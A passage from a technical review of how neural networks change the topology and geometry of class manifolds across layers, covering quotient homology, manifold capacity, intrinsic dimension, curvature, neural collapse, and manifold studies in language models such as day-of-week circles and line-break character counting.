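Beshkov located the overlaps more precisely in a smaller experiment, nesting four spheres of radius 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 and assigning them alternately to two classes. The spheres were circles in two dimensions, ordinary spheres in three, or their equivalent in four. For each dimension, ten networks with hidden layers of 25 neurons and two outputs learned to classify 2,000 points.

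In the network that Beshkov plots layer by layer, points fell into overlaps between regions only in the last layer, both before and after training. The number of dimensions may explain this. Two flat three-dimensional pieces placed at random in a 25-dimensional space almost never meet, but two pieces in a plane often do. Regions that the hidden layers had ample room to keep apart could therefore overlap when the last layer reduced 25 numbers to two.

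That layer has no activation function, so it is a linear readout. If the network classified the spheres correctly, the classes were linearly separable before the overlaps occurred, and any loss of holes there did not help separate them. Similarly, the hand-built ReLU network separated the disc from the ring one layer before the ring lost its hole.

Training shrank the volume of the overlapping regions but increased their number, though the increase was significant only for the ordinary spheres and the ones in four dimensions. Beshkov interprets the increase as the network learning to merge more of its input. However, the number of regions doesn't measure how many holes or pieces the merging removed.

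### Weak points of the quotient method

The method detects only overlaps and ignores rank loss. Beshkov proves that ignoring rank loss is harmless if the part of the class manifold inside each region is convex. The points that an affine map sends to the same output then form a flat slice of a convex piece, so collapsing them removes no holes. The method can fail when a ring lies wholly inside one region. If the network projects that region onto a line, the ring becomes a segment and loses its hole, but no two regions overlap, so the method does not detect the change.

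The condition cannot strictly hold for all the data in the experiments. If a region reaches the inner wall of a spherical shell, the part of the shell inside that region is not convex, however small the region is. A piece of a hollow sphere is also never convex unless it is a single point. Beshkov gives a weaker condition, that every set of points merged by rank loss alone can be shrunk to a point without leaving the set. This may hold in such cases.

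The rank check is a more direct defence. Beshkov computed the rank in every region containing data, for all three synthetic datasets, and found very few regions of low rank. Where the rank is full, the network is one-to-one on the region, so convexity does not matter. This defence can't cover an output layer of two neurons, such as the original networks had, because its rank is at most 2 and two of the datasets are three-dimensional. The defence looks weaker still for images, because the rank fell so far around the MNIST digits.

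Beshkov also offers evidence that regions become small enough for the condition to hold in larger networks. In the third and fourth layers of the widest network trained on MNIST, each region contained only one of the 60,000 images. The regions are therefore small compared with the spacing of the data, but a single image gives no information about the shape of its class within the region.

The method can miss gluings. The number of possible on-off patterns doubles with every neuron, so the method examines only regions that contain at least one data point, and misses any gluing in a region that the class manifold passes through but where no sample fell. To save time, it also skips pairs of regions further apart than a set threshold, which can miss more. Each missed gluing makes the topology seem to last longer, which biases the result towards the slow decline that Beshkov reports. In tests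 on curves that small networks had learned to draw, the method usually did better than persistent homology, but Beshkov points out one clear miss and one arguable miss among ten supplementary examples.

The linear program can report false gluings because it accepts any point of a region, whether or not it could be a data point. For example, a network that folds the number line at zero gives −0.8 and 0.8 the same output. If the positive data extend only from 0.2 to 0.4, the network never glues −0.8 to any of them, but the program still finds 0.8 and reports an overlap. False gluings can merge separate pieces or create loops, so they could lower or raise the curves. Beshkov does not estimate how often they occur in the rerun.

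In the worst case, the method solves a linear program for every pair of data points. That is about 30 million programs for 7,800 points and about 1.8 billion for the 60,000 training images of MNIST, where each program has 784 unknowns. Describing the regions also takes a lot of computation when the input has many dimensions. Beshkov's layer-by-layer Betti numbers therefore exist only for data in two or three dimensions, and no one has tested whether persistent homology exaggerates the early loss of topology as much in image classifiers.

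### The topological studies compared

| Study | Data | What it tracked | Measure | Result | What the measure can confuse with topology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naitzat and colleagues | Discs, linked tori, nested shells | One class at a time | Betti numbers at one scale, distance in graph steps | Fall with depth, fastest with ReLU | Squeezing that brings separate parts of a class close together |
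| Wheeler and colleagues | Nine discs in a larger disc | Loops of the surrounding class | Landscape norm, rescaled straight-line distance | Rises, then falls; higher after more training | Holes that widen or narrow |
| Wheeler and colleagues | MNIST | All ten digits together | Landscape norm of local homology | Falls, then rises | Classes spreading out along separate rays |
| Shahidullah | Klein bottle with random noise | Clusters of activations | Barcodes | Similar loops in the first two layers, then noise | Changes in which points the clusters contain |
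| Magai and Ayzenberg | CIFAR-10 | One class at a time | Total length of bars | Falls with depth | A class that shrinks |
| Suresh and colleagues | ImageNet | Single images | Pieces and holes in an array of activations | Falls steeply towards the last layers | Smaller arrays and pooling |
| Beshkov and Einevoll | MNIST | Test images of all digits | Rank of the network's affine map | Much lower after training | Lost dimensions that leave holes and pieces unchanged |
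| Beshkov | Discs, linked tori, nested shells | One class | Betti numbers at one scale, distance in graph steps | Fast fall in the early layers | Squeezing, as in the 2020 study |
| Beshkov | Discs, linked tori, nested shells | One class | Quotient homology | Slower fall | Missed gluings, which look like preserved topology, and false ones |
| Beshkov | Nested spheres | Both classes | Overlapping regions | Overlaps only in the last layer | Gluing that leaves Betti numbers unchanged |
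| Shaw and colleagues | Nine discs in a larger disc | The discs | Number of pieces, counted as never rising | Falls, 3.6 layers later in predictive coding networks | Squeezing, and any rise between layers |

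## Whether class manifolds become flatter and smaller

Squeezing, shrinking or bending a class changed the topological measurements in the last two sections even when its true Betti numbers stayed the same. Direct measurements of geometry in trained image classifiers show that classes become smaller and easier to separate with depth, and that their estimated dimension usually rises before it falls. There is little evidence that the classes become less curved.

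### Curvature, intrinsic dimension and radius

"Flattening" can refer to a decrease in curvature, intrinsic dimension or radius, which can change independently. *Curvature* is how sharply a manifold bends, so a circle of radius r has curvature 1/r. *Intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the manifold. *Radius* is how far a class extends from its centre, usually relative to the distance between the centres of different classes.

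| Change | Curvature | Intrinsic dimension | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unroll a Swiss roll | Falls to zero | Stays at 2 | Grows |
| Shrink a sphere to a tenth of its size | Becomes ten times larger | Stays at 2 | Falls to a tenth |
| Project a flat disc onto a line | Stays at zero | Falls from 2 to 1 | Stays the same |

A class that shrinks towards a point therefore becomes more curved, unless it also changes shape.

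The ratio between the distance along the manifold and the straight-line distance between two points is a measure of bending that does not depend on size. Brahma and colleagues estimated distances along the manifold from a graph that links neighbouring data points, so stray links can make the manifold look flatter than it is.

To estimate intrinsic dimension, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, used the *two-nearest-neighbour estimator*. For each data point, let r₁ and r₂ be the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and let μ = r₂/r₁. If the data are about equally dense throughout this small neighbourhood, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows like its radius to the power d, so the nearest neighbour is closer than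 r₂/m with probability (1/m)ᵈ. Therefore

P(μ > m) = m⁻ᵈ,

and the most likely value of d, given N data points, is

d = N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N).

The median of the ratio μ is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.008 in 90, so in high dimensions the method depends on tiny differences between distances. Ansuini and colleagues treat dimension estimates above about 20 as lower bounds. Shrinking the whole class does not change μ, so a low estimate does not show that a class is small.

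### How many classes a layer can separate

*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) calculates how the radius and dimension of class manifolds affect how easily a hyperplane can separate them. In its setup, a layer of N neurons contains P class manifolds, and each whole manifold is randomly labeled +1 or −1. The *manifold capacity* α is the largest ratio P/N at which, with high probability, some hyperplane through the origin separates the +1 manifolds from the −1 manifolds. The theory applies when P and N are both large.

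The capacity is highest when every class is a single point. For P points in general position, a classical result of Cover gives the number of labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can achieve:

2 × [C(P − 1, 0) + C(P − 1, 1) + … + C(P − 1, N − 1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Four points in a plane allow 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings. The share is exactly half whenever P = 2N, and for large N it drops sharply from nearly all to nearly none around that value. The capacity for points is therefore 2.

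At the other extreme, each class fills an unbounded flat subspace of dimension D. A hyperplane avoids cutting a class like this only if its normal vector is perpendicular to all D directions of the class. For P classes this uses up PD of the N dimensions and leaves N − PD in which to separate P points. Setting P = 2(N − PD) gives a capacity of 2/(1 + 2D). Any class of dimension D falls between the two extremes:

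1/2 ≤ 1/α ≤ 1/2 + D.

Chung and colleagues found that a class of moderate size and high dimension behaves like a ball with some radius R and dimension D. The hyperplane has to clear the edge of the ball as well as its centre, which has the same effect as demanding a margin of R√D around a point:

α ≈ α₀(R√D / √(1 + R²)), where 1/α₀(κ) is the average of max(0, κ − t)² over a standard normal t.

Here the distance from the origin to the centre of each class is 1. The radius R of a class manifold hardly matters while R√D is well below 1, where D is the manifold's dimension. For a 100-dimensional manifold, this means a radius well below 0.1.

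R and D in this formula are effective values. The best separating hyperplane depends on at most one point from the convex hull of each class. This *anchor point* moves as the other classes change position or label. R measures how far the anchor points lie from the centre, and D measures how many directions they spread over. Chung and colleagues give the example of an ellipsoid with 200 axes, 190 of them a tenth as long as the other ten, which has an effective dimension of only about 14 when it is small.

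The effective dimension can also be much higher than the intrinsic dimension. The curve (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …) has intrinsic dimension 1 but extends in as many directions as it has coordinates. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes rippled curves of this kind in a language model. A hyperplane that separates two classes also separates their convex hulls, so the capacity depends on how many directions a class extends in, even if its intrinsic dimension is low.

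### Capacity in trained image classifiers

Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, applied this theory to networks trained on ImageNet. They took 50 classes at a time and represented each by its 10% highest-scoring images. In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, the classes' effective dimension fell from more than 80 near the input to about 20 just before the output, and their radius shrank from more than 1.4 to 0.8. Capacity rose mostly in the last layers, where it was about ten times higher than at the input, measured relative to the capacity for randomly grouped images.

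Putting rounded versions of these numbers into the formula shows how much each change contributes.

| Dimension D | Radius R | Capacity | Neurons needed for 50 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.4 | 0.019 | 2,700 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 0.031 | 1,600 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 0.070 | 710 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.114 | 440 |

The lower dimension alone raises the capacity nearly fourfold, and the smaller radius alone raises it 1.7-fold. Cohen and colleagues also found that the lower dimension contributes more when they replaced the classes with balls. Balls with each layer's dimension but the input layer's radius had 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones. The table gives 62% for the last layer.

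Training causes most of this improvement, because the same architecture with random weights improved capacity very little. When Cohen and colleagues shuffled the images among the classes, the geometry of the shuffled classes stayed the same from layer to layer and resembled that of the real classes at the input. So in pixel space, the images of one class are about as spread out as images picked at random.

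The dimension fell overall but rose in some intermediate layers. Among single operations, ReLU usually reduced the radius but raised the dimension, while pooling, which keeps the strongest activation in each small area, reduced both. Only sequences of trained layers gave a consistent improvement.

These results are good evidence for untangling in the wide sense, because capacity directly measures linear separability. They do not show that classes must shrink. *Neural population geometry* (2021) points out that different combinations of radius and dimension can give the same separability. Random labelling is also a harder test than ordinary classification, because it puts about half the classes on each side instead of picking out one class at a time. Chung and colleagues show that capacity can be much higher when few classes have the label +1, as long as the classes are not too large.

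The original theory assumes that classes have random positions and orientations. GLUE (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency), a framework Chou and colleagues introduced in 2025, drops this assumption. It defines capacity as the number of classes divided by the critical number of neurons for separating them, and estimates that critical number from the data. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses the critical number to study delayed generalisation, and reports that it tracks feature learning better than measures based on weight changes. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) uses GLUE to look for warning signs of poor performance on unfamiliar data. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) extends the theory to predicting numbers instead of classes, and again finds that capacity falls as the dimension of the manifolds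 rises.

### Dimension rises and then falls

Ansuini and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of the seven largest ImageNet classes, with 500 images each, in 14 trained networks. In the VGG and ResNet families, it rose to a peak of 100 to 120 between 20% and 40% of the way through the network, then fell steadily. For images from all classes, the estimated dimension in the last hidden layer ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to 25 in AlexNet. Networks with a lower dimension in that layer tended to make fewer errors on test images (correlation 0.94).

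In *On the hidden layer-to-layer topology of the representations of reality*, Gafvert, Grindrod and colleagues (2024) found the same shape in a 104-layer residual network for CIFAR-10. They passed 10,000 test images from all ten classes through the network and applied the same estimator at eight points in the network.

| Layer | Width | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3,072 | 32.4 |
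| First ReLU | 16,384 | 51.2 |
| End of first stack | 65,536 | 93.5 |
| End of second stack | 32,768 | 67.0 |
| End of third stack | 16,384 | 44.9 |
| Average pooling | 256 | 16.2 |
| Linear layer | 10 | 8.1 |
| Softmax | 10 | 2.8 |

Random subsamples of 80% of the images gave nearly the same values. The estimator's bias cannot explain the rise either, because the estimator underestimates high dimensions more than low ones, which would make the peak look lower.

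Gafvert and colleagues also computed barcodes at each layer. They measured the prominence of a loop as the logarithm of the ratio of its death scale to its birth scale, which uniform stretching does not change. The total prominence of all loops fell over the layers where the dimension rose.

### Whether folding causes the rise

Gafvert and colleagues explain both results by *pleating*, in which the network folds the data manifold repeatedly until it fills extra dimensions, much as a curve can fill a surface. They also suggest that pleating makes networks vulnerable to tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image, because it brings very different inputs close together.

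Folding can't raise a manifold's true dimension. Beshkov divides the input space into regions, and a ReLU network is affine on each one. An affine map never raises the dimension of a piece, and a finite number of d-dimensional pieces cannot form a shape of higher dimension, so a curve would need infinitely many folds to fill a surface.

Folding could still raise the estimate because the data are finite. If the folded sheets lie closer together than neighbouring data points within a sheet, a point's nearest neighbours may belong to other sheets, and the stack of sheets looks like a solid block. A large enough sample would reveal the gaps, but collecting one is impractical, because in 32 dimensions ten times as many images would reduce the spacing between neighbours by only 7%.

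Ansuini and colleagues tested a different explanation, that the input varies mostly in a few directions irrelevant to the task. They shifted the brightness of each MNIST image by a random amount, the same for every pixel, that varied greatly between images. The estimated dimension of the input fell from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on these images still reached about 98% accuracy. The dimension of its representations rose in the early layers and fell in later ones, whereas on ordinary MNIST there had been no early rise.

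The brightness experiment shows that the estimate can rise without any folding. An invertible linear map that shrinks the brightness direction almost to nothing would raise the estimate back to about 13. Photographs vary widely in brightness and contrast, so early layers that suppress this variation would produce a similar rise.

The loops do not show what made the dimension rise. In high-dimensional data, distances between points become more alike, so a loop appears and fills in at nearly the same scale. Loops would therefore become less prominent whatever the cause. Comparing neighbours between layers would be a more direct test. If pleating is responsible, many images should be close neighbours in one layer after being far apart in the previous one. Gafvert and colleagues do not report this comparison, and until someone makes it, the suppression of irrelevant variation is the better-supported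 explanation.

### Whether trained networks reduce curvature

The first measurements of curvature gave opposite results. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole and colleagues found that, in networks with random weights, the image of a circle became more curved with depth while the decision boundaries became flatter. Brahma and colleagues found that data manifolds flattened with depth, but they used deep belief networks, an early design, on Swiss rolls and images of faces.

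Kaufman and Azencot, in *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*, measured curvature in trained VGG and ResNet classifiers. They fitted a quadratic approximation to the manifold around each image and averaged the absolute values of its principal curvatures, which describe how fast the manifold bends away from its tangent space. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average curvature rose from 0.00016 at the input to 3.0 at the output. Most of the rise came in the first block and the final linear layer, with a long plateau between them.

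Training raised the curvature in the last layers. VGG networks with random weights had curvature similar to that of trained networks in their first half, but essentially zero curvature in their final layers. Trained networks with a larger jump in curvature at the end tended to be more accurate. Mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels, reduced curvature about tenfold in most layers, but the jump remained.

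The curvature is low at the input partly because of the method. The estimate needs more close neighbours of each image than the dataset contains, so Kaufman and Azencot made 1,024 variants of each image by removing some of its ten weakest components in each colour channel. Each variant is the original minus a few fixed patterns, so in pixel space they all lie in a flat subspace, and the curvature there is bound to be near zero. The variants also differ only in faint detail, so the method does not measure how a class bends as an object turns or moves.

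The size of the jump at the output is hard to interpret because of a similar problem. They average curvature over every direction perpendicular to the manifold. A circle of radius 1 bends in only one of these, so its average curvature is about 0.002 in the 512 dimensions of the pooling layer and 0.11 in the ten dimensions of the output. Narrowing the layer could therefore multiply the average by more than 50 without bending the manifold any further. Training must still have some effect, because the random networks narrow in the same way without a jump.

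A rise in curvature at that point also can't help separate the classes, because the final layer is affine. Wei, Yang and colleagues proved in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) that a one-to-one affine map leaves linear separability unchanged. An affine map that merges points can only make separation harder. But an invertible affine map can change curvature a great deal. For example, the parabola y = x² has curvature 2 at its lowest point, and shrinking the x-axis tenfold raises this to 200.

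Using a method that does not rely on derivatives, Ansuini and colleagues also found that representations stay curved. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, it took about 200 principal components to explain 90% of the variance, although the estimated intrinsic dimension was only about 18. A flat manifold would need about as many components as its dimension. They concluded that networks reduce dimension without necessarily flattening the representations.

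Ordinary trained image classifiers therefore do not seem to reduce curvature steadily with depth. The best evidence for a steady reduction comes from small networks on simple data.

### Ricci flow across layers

A different kind of curvature, called Ricci curvature, is more clearly linked to classification. *Ricci flow* changes distances on a manifold over time, shrinking regions of positive curvature and expanding regions of negative curvature. *Neural Feature Geometry Evolves as Discrete Ricci Flow* (Hehl, von Renesse and Weber, 2025) compares this process with how feature geometry changes from layer to layer in more than 20,000 ReLU networks trained to separate two classes.

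They linked each data point to its nearest neighbours and assigned a curvature to every link. For a link between u and v,

curvature = 1 − W(u, v) / d(u, v),

where d(u, v) is the number of steps between u and v, which is 1 for linked points. W(u, v) is the average number of steps it takes to move the neighbours of u onto the neighbours of v in the cheapest way. In a triangle of three linked points, u and v share a neighbour, so half of the neighbours need not move and the other half move one step. W is 1/2 and the curvature is 1/2. If one link joins two separate triangles, three neighbours have to move a total of five steps, so that W is 5/3 and the curvature of the joining link is −2/3.

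Links within a cluster therefore tend to have positive curvature, and links between clusters tend to have negative curvature. Under Ricci flow, the clusters tighten and move apart. Hehl and colleagues report that the networks changed distances in a similar way, and that the classes became separable as clusters formed in the graph.

They also proved that wide enough linear layers with random weights preserve the neighbour graph with high probability, whereas adding ReLU can rewire it. For 1,000 points, the bound guarantees a preserved graph with 99% probability only from about 8,200 neurons, and only if each point's distances to its k-th and (k+1)-th nearest neighbours differ by at least 10%.

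Changes like those of Ricci flow are not evidence of flattening, because a round sphere under Ricci flow stays round and shrinks to a point while its curvature grows without limit. The results of Hehl and colleagues fit classes that contract and separate, as the untangling and collapse accounts describe.

### Neural collapse in the last layers

Neural collapse takes this contraction to its limit, where all training images of a class have the same activation. The main measure that Papyan and colleagues used is

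NC1 = trace(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C,

where Σ_W is the within-class covariance defined earlier, Σ_B is the covariance of the C class means, and Σ_B† is its pseudoinverse, which inverts Σ_B in the directions in which the means differ and is zero in all others. For two classes with means at 1 and −1 on a line and a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class, NC1 is 0.01/2 = 0.005. Stretching the whole space uniformly does not change it.

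NC1 measures the spread within classes only in directions in which the class means differ. Ten class means differ in at most nine directions, so in a layer of 512 neurons, spread in at least 503 directions has no effect on NC1. A value near zero shows that classes are tight in the directions that separate their means, but a class could still extend far in other directions.

Papyan and colleagues found this late-training collapse just before the final linear layer in three types of convolutional network, across seven image datasets. Networks that stop training earlier may not reach it. AlexNet, which never fits all of ImageNet's training images, still had a class radius of 0.8 in its last feature layer, comparable to the distance between classes.

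Weaker forms of the same contraction appear in earlier layers. He and Su (*A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, 2023) tracked a ratio like NC1 across all the layers of a network and found that, after training, each layer reduced it by roughly the same factor. The shortening of bars that Magai and Ayzenberg measured on CIFAR-10 fits this pattern. But grouping by class can also come late. Kaufman and Azencot cite Doimo and colleagues, who found that in a 152-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, an image's nearest neighbours began to share its class only around layer 142.

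### Why collapse is more than a linear classifier needs

A linear layer can classify perfectly even when the classes have infinite radius. Suppose each of ten classes fills an unbounded flat subspace of dimension 50 in a layer of 512 neurons, and the subspaces are in general position. The directions within the classes span 10 × 50 = 500 dimensions, which leaves 12 dimensions perpendicular to all of them. Projected onto those 12 dimensions, each class becomes a single point, and a linear layer can separate the ten points under any labelling.

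Zhang (2026), in *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds*, gives a similar result. If two classes have different means and their total variance stays bounded as the number of dimensions grows, samples from them become linearly separable with high probability, without either class shrinking to a point. The theorem also depends heavily on a condition on the direction of projection, because along a random direction the gap between the means shrinks as fast as the spread within each class when dimensions are added.

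Training continues to change the network after it classifies every image correctly, because the loss can still fall. For two classes, the loss on an image is log(1 + exp(−s)), where s is the score in favour of the correct class. This is positive however large s is, so training continues to raise the scores. The loss is also convex in s, so for a given average score, the average loss is lowest when all images have the same score. This favours reducing the spread within each class along the direction the classifier uses. The loss does not depend on the spread in other directions, so any shrinking there must have another cause, such as the usual penalty on large weights.

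In networks trained to this stage, layers therefore do more than untangle the classes, because the within-class spread keeps falling after a hyperplane can separate the training images. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, found a similar sequence across depth. In sufficiently deep networks, the early layers made the classes linearly separable. The later layers, the "tunnel", compressed them with little effect on accuracy, but made the representations less useful for unfamiliar data.

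## Whether the accounts carry over to language models

A language model reads a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or word fragments, and predicts the next one. Like an image classifier, it ends in a linear layer, but it has no small set of classes to separate. Researchers have therefore looked for other kinds of manifolds in it, such as the set of activations that represent the days of the week.

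### What next-token prediction changes

Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. For each position in the text, it computes a point in 4,096-dimensional space, and each layer adds a correction to that point. The last layer turns the point into one score per vocabulary token.

If contexts are grouped into classes by their next token, the classes overlap, because the same words can precede "floor" in one document and "mat" in another. Training rewards the model for giving both tokens a suitable probability. The geometric arguments in earlier sections assumed disjoint classes.

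Neural collapse in its original form is also impossible here, because C class means separated by the widest possible equal angles span C − 1 dimensions. With 128,000 classes, that is about 30 times the width of the layer.

Two manifolds can be linked in 4,096 dimensions only if their dimensions add up to at least 4,095. Estimates of manifold dimension in language models are in the tens, so linking is not an obstacle at this width. A language model therefore has no topological need to glue points together, though its architecture allows it to, because residual connections and attention can both fold space.

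### Different prompts get different activations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a transformer almost surely sends different prompts to different activations at the last token. The theorem covers all prompts up to a fixed length, random starting weights and any finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. The proof has four steps:

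1. Take two different prompts, and let h(θ) be the squared distance between their final activations when the model has weights θ. Every component of the model is real-analytic (a power series describes it near each point), provided that its activation function is smooth in this sense, as GELU is. So h is real-analytic too.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. One choice of weights that distinguishes the prompts rules out the first case. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one, in which an attention head copies information from the first position where the prompts differ.
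3. Random starting weights miss a set of volume zero with probability 1. A gradient step cannot squash a region of positive volume into such a set, so the trained weights miss it as well.
4. The number of prompts is finite, so the same holds for all pairs at once.

They also compared 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no collisions at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no exact collisions in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models, even after rounding activations to 8 bits.

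The theorem does not settle whether a model simplifies the topology of a continuous manifold, because a map that is one-to-one on a finite set is guaranteed to preserve only the topology of that set, which consists of separate points. For example, suppose we pick 1,000 random points on a circle and drop their second coordinate. This map sends (x, y) and (x, −y) to the same point, so it turns the circle into a segment, which has no loop. But with probability 1, no two of the 1,000 points have the same first coordinate, so the map is one-to-one on the sample. Nikolaou and colleagues accept that the components of a transformer are not one-to-one as functions on the whole space.

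The same reasoning should apply to an image classifier with GELU activations, because there are only finitely many images with 8-bit pixels. Such a network could fold the plane and still map each possible image to a different output.

Schulte and Rügamer also point out that, because there are finitely many token sequences, the set of activations has intrinsic dimension exactly zero at every layer. Any curve or surface that researchers find in a language model's activations is therefore fitted through separate points, and they need other evidence that the space between those points represents anything.

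### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such shapes with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar directions and plotted the activations reconstructed from each group. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each lay on a circle in calendar order.

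They then gave three models problems such as "Two days from Monday is".

| Model | Days correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12, so GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the task. In the other two models, Engels and colleagues moved the activation for one day to another day's place on the circle, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did, so these models compute with the circle.

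Naitzat and colleagues' claim is about holes within a single class, so a surviving circle doesn't contradict it. This circle runs through seven concepts, the days of the week, and each day could be a cluster without holes. The circle also fits untangling, because a straight line can separate any corner of a heptagon from the other six. If the days lay along a straight line, a single threshold could separate only the first or the last from the rest.

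It is also doubtful that the circle is a loop. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 give a loop bar from 0.87 to 1.95, so a barcode cannot distinguish seven separate states from a ring. Engels and colleagues noted that the points were mostly discontinuous, but found that adding "very early" or "very late" to a day moved its activation towards the previous or the next day.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the gaps more thoroughly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week and moved the layer 2 activation along it in equal steps. The activations at layer 28 changed little near each day and quickly between days.

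The gaps did not encode the time of day either. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much as clock times did. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move off the circle, in the direction that distinguishes late from early, changed it by one to two hours.

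Gupta and colleagues then took more than 32,000 excerpts of web text ending in a day of the week. After they subtracted the shift that each context gives to all seven days, the activations formed seven clusters, which topologically are seven pieces with no loop. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that part of the staircase comes from the seven output tokens for the days. Days are also discrete to begin with, so a concept that varies continuously could behave differently.

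The positions of stars are one candidate for a manifold that language models represent. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, decoded a spherical map of the night sky from most of the open models of about 100 billion parameters that they examined, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. Decoding alone does not show that the models use the sphere.

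### Counting characters on a curve

The best evidence that a language model uses a curved manifold comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line already contains.

The researchers averaged the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The averages trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Replacing the activation's component in those six dimensions with the average for a different count changed whether the model predicted a line break.

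A second curve represents the width of the line. To compare the two curves, an *attention head* multiplies each activation by a matrix and takes the dot product of the results. Before the multiplication, the vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, it is close to 1 wherever the count is slightly below the width. The head has in effect rotated one curve so that it aligns with the other at a small offset, and it therefore responds when the line is nearly full. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters remain.

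Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces. A plane separates the combinations in which the word fits from those in which it does not. If 42 characters of a 50-character line are used, eight remain, and a word that needs ten has to go on the next line. On real text, a plane fitted to the averages ranked a randomly chosen true line break above a randomly chosen other position 91% of the time.

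This untangles the data without simplifying it. The curve of counts has two ends and no hole, so its Betti numbers are 1, 0, 0 from the start, and rotating it doesn't merge any points. The early layers add curvature rather than flattening the data. In the first layer, each relevant head's output lies along an almost straight line, but their sum is curved, and the second layer curves it further. The paper explains that 150 positions on a straight line would either be too close together to distinguish or require very long vectors, whereas a curve can keep them apart with vectors of similar length. Different counts and word lengths also remain distinct almost to the end, so the model doesn't collapse the two outcomes to two points.

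Small networks trained only to add two numbers modulo n offer a case in which topology does change. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that the first layer of such a network represents the pairs of inputs as either a torus or a disc, and uses Betti numbers to tell them apart. The disc comes from adding two vectors. If the inputs are angles a and b on a circle, the sum of their unit vectors has

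length 2cos((a − b)/2) along the direction (a + b)/2,

where a negative length means the opposite direction. Swapping a and b gives the same point, so the map glues. On the torus, all pairs with the same total form a loop. On the disc, that loop becomes a straight segment through the centre. Each class has lost its hole, but the segments of all the classes now cross at the centre, so this simplification has not separated them.

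### Loops across the layers

Other studies have measured whole collections of prompts without choosing a concept first. In *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) examined four 32-layer models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. Each point was the last-token activation of one prompt, and they linked it to its four nearest neighbours. They then used *zigzag persistence*, which tracks features across layers instead of across distance scales. Roughly, a loop survives into the next layer if it still exists in the links and triangles that the two layers share.

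Loops born in the early layers mostly vanished within a few layers. Those born in the middle layers lasted longest, and the last two or three layers created many new ones. The network therefore did not remove loops steadily, though the main curves show shares of loops, not the number in each layer.

The loops are unlikely to be holes in a manifold. There were tens of thousands per layer, from at most 8,000 prompts, and Gardinazzi and colleagues had chosen four neighbours because that setting gave the most holes. The results are better evidence of how much the prompts change neighbours, which is also how the researchers interpret them. They tested this interpretation by deleting five consecutive layers at a time. On a test of commonsense reasoning, deleting early layers reduced accuracy almost to chance, while deleting layers just after the middle had little effect.

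Studies that computed barcodes over a range of distances found far fewer loops. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) compared activations for short and long time horizons and found no architecture with many lasting loops. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-IV* (2026) reports a few short-lived loops and almost no voids at any layer or stage of training. If these results are right, there was little topology to simplify, but the analyses could also have missed holes because the samples were small and the activations had thousands of dimensions.

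### Intrinsic dimension by layer

Measurements of intrinsic dimension agree better with one another. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) found that the dimension rises and then falls across the layers of transformers for images and proteins, though models differ in the final layers. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), Cheng, Doimo and colleagues extended this to five language models of width 4,096. They used 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections, and a version of the two-nearest-neighbour estimator that can also use more distant neighbours.

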